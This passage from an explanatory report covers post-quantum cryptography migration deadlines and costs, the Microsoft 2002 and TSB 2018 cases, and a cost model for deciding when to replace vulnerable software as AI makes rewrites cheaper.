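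The next replacement will cost less if the company doesn't build the current algorithms permanently into its programs. Engineers call a system *cryptographically agile* if its owner can change algorithms with little disruption. Vought describes what this may take. The program calls a standard library, and a settings file specifies the algorithm, so an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the program. Both ends of a connection negotiate a method they share but refuse obsolete ones, because an attacker could otherwise interfere with the negotiation to force them to use a weak method. The hardware that stores keys also has to accept new types.

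Organisations pay for agility before they need it. An agile order system could switch from ML-KEM to another method in days, whereas a controller with the algorithm fixed in its chip would need new hardware.

### Deadlines, costs and progress

An executive order of 22 June 2026 brought forward the US government's 2035 target for its most important civilian systems. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means, as The Hacker News (2026) explains, so key establishment has to change first. Signatures can be replaced later, because learning to forge one doesn't reveal earlier messages.

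| Date | Who | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security agencies | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish migrating their own systems |
| 2029 | Google | Finish its own switch |
| End of 2030 | US civilian agencies | Use post-quantum key establishment on the most important systems |
| After 2030 | Users of NIST standards | NIST discourages RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key length |
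| End of 2031 | US civilian agencies | Use post-quantum signatures on the most important systems |
| 2035 | US civilian agencies | Migrate the remaining systems |
| After 2035 | Users of NIST standards | NIST no longer allows the old public-key methods |

The last date comes from EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

In 2024 the US government estimated that migrating its priority civilian systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion. The estimate excludes military and intelligence systems, and OMB describes the agencies' figures as rough order-of-magnitude estimates. Spread evenly over eleven years, the cost is about $650 million a year. If agencies now have to do the same work in the five years from 2027 to 2031, they will need about $1.4 billion a year, even if the shorter schedule doesn't raise the total.

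Some of the money has to go on hardware, because many old machines lack the speed, memory or bandwidth for the new methods. Vought tells agencies to combine the change with planned upgrades and to prioritise replacing equipment that can't support it. An agency that buys a router without post-quantum support in 2027 may have to buy another by 2030.

Most of the work still lies ahead. Vought's timetable has agencies making inventories in 2026 and 2027 and running pilots in 2027 and 2028. Software is further along than the agencies, since Signal and Microsoft's cryptographic library already include post-quantum key establishment. The work extends well beyond libraries. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers network protocols, cryptographic hardware, the systems that issue digital certificates, and the applications that depend on all of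 these.

### Microsoft in 2002 and TSB in 2018

In 2002, Microsoft stopped work on Windows features for two months to retrain 8,500 employees, which took about 1,400 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year in today's money, the halt cost about $280 million. Healey uses an estimate that the worms of the time cost about $42 billion a year. If the halt prevented just 1% of one average year's losses, it saved society more than it cost, though Microsoft itself bore few of those losses.

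The benefits took time to appear. SQL Slammer struck in January 2003, after the halt, and customers gained nothing from safer new software until they installed it. Layered defences spread in the same years, so the halt's own effect is hard to isolate. The redesign was also relatively cheap, because Microsoft changed how its employees wrote and checked software but kept most of the Windows code, so customers didn't have to retrain or move their data.

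The British bank TSB incurred almost every kind of cost in the first table. In April 2018 it moved about five million customers from its former owner's computers to a new platform, mostly over one weekend. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail. Up to 1.9 million people could not use their accounts, and criminals exploited the confusion to defraud customers. The bank did not return to normal until December. The failure cost it £330 million that year, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May criticised the decision to move nearly everything at once and found gaps in the testing.

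TSB was changing its supplier, but a bank that replaced its system for security reasons would run the same risk. Moving in stages limits the damage if the new system works badly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had switched only five medical centres to its new health records system when it paused the rollout, so most of its hospitals were still using the old one.

### When waiting pays

AI is making software cheaper to replace, so a company may save money by waiting, but the old system keeps causing losses in the meantime. Suppose the price of the $10 million order system falls by 40% a year, and the old system causes $2 million a year in losses that the new one would prevent. The last column shows the result if those losses are $5 million a year instead.

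| When the company starts | Price of the rewrite | Total with losses of $2 million a year | Total with losses of $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10 million | **$10 million**, no wait | **$10 million, the lowest** |
| After one year | $6 million | $8 million | $11 million |
| After two years | $3.6 million | **$7.6 million, the lowest** | $13.6 million |
| After three years | $2.2 million | $8.2 million | $17.2 million |

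At $2 million a year, the company should wait two years. The first year of waiting lowers the price by $4 million and the second by $2.4 million, both more than the losses. The third would save only about $1.4 million. At $5 million a year, even the first year's saving is too small, so the company should start at once. In general, waiting another year pays only if

r · C > L

where C is the current price, r is the share by which it will fall over the year, and L is the year's avoidable losses.

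The value of r has to cover the whole project. If AI cuts the $4 million engineering cost by 40% but leaves the other $6 million unchanged, waiting a year saves $1.6 million. That is less than $2 million, so the company should start now even with the lower losses. A manager who has seen how cheaply AI translates code could easily overestimate the benefit of waiting.

The company can also apply the rule to each part of the system. Suppose the code that reads strangers' orders would cost $1 million of the $10 million to replace but causes half of the losses. Waiting a year would save $400,000 on replacing that code but add $1 million in losses, so the company should replace it now. The other $9 million of code also causes losses of $1 million a year, and the company should wait three years to replace it. Replacement and losses would then total about $5.9 million, less than if the company replaced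 everything at once on any date.

### Faster attackers and a single huge loss

So far the losses have stayed the same every year. If attackers improve and losses double each year, from $2 million to $4 million and then $8 million, the second year of waiting costs more than it saves, so the company should start after one year instead of two.

A rewrite also takes time. If it takes two years, a company that starts today will still run the old system for those two years. Starting a year later adds a third year, in which losses would be $8 million. That is more than the $4 million the company would save on the price by waiting, so it should start now. Faster attackers therefore matter most for the slowest projects, because their owners have to decide based on losses several years away.

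Nobody knows how fast attackers will improve. If the company thinks losses are equally likely to stay at $2 million or double every year, the third year's losses average $5 million, still more than the $4 million saving. Waiting a year to find out which forecast is right, then choosing the best date, costs $15.8 million on average, while starting now costs $15 million. Both figures include losses until the new system is ready. Waiting for better information would cost much less if the rewrite took only a few months.

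The chance of one catastrophic loss can also change the answer. If the company also faces a 1% chance each year of a $300 million theft, its average loss rises from the original $2 million a year to $5 million, and it should start at once. If the chance is 0.5%, the average loss rises to only $3.5 million, and the company should wait a year. No company can tell those two chances apart from its own records, because at 0.5% it would expect one such theft every 200 years.

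The calculation should include only losses that the replacement would prevent. A safer programming language would not have stopped the Binance thieves, who had valid credentials. If the chance of a $300 million theft is 1% a year and a rewrite would prevent half of such thefts, the expected saving is $1.5 million a year instead of $3 million. A cheaper measure, such as a limit on transfers, may prevent more of these thefts, so the company should install it first and then recalculate.

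The average loss is also a poor guide if one loss would end the company. Owners who would lose everything might reasonably pay more than that average to avoid the risk. But if thieves took $300 million from a company worth $100 million, its owners would lose at most $100 million, and customers and creditors would bear the rest. A 1% chance of that theft each year then costs the owners an average of $1 million a year, so they would wait a year even though society would gain if they started now.

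Encryption differs from the order system because some of the harm from waiting can't be undone. If a hospital sends patient records encrypted with an old method in 2027 and an attacker stores them, changing the method in 2030 won't protect those copies. Waiting also saves less than it does for the order system, since standard libraries already contain much of the new code. The hospital therefore has good reason to change the method now. A water company whose sensor reports only today's pressure has little to fear from somebody reading it in 2035, so it can wait to change that connection until it replaces the sensor. The commands that open its valves are different, because a forged command could do harm as soon as anyone could produce one.
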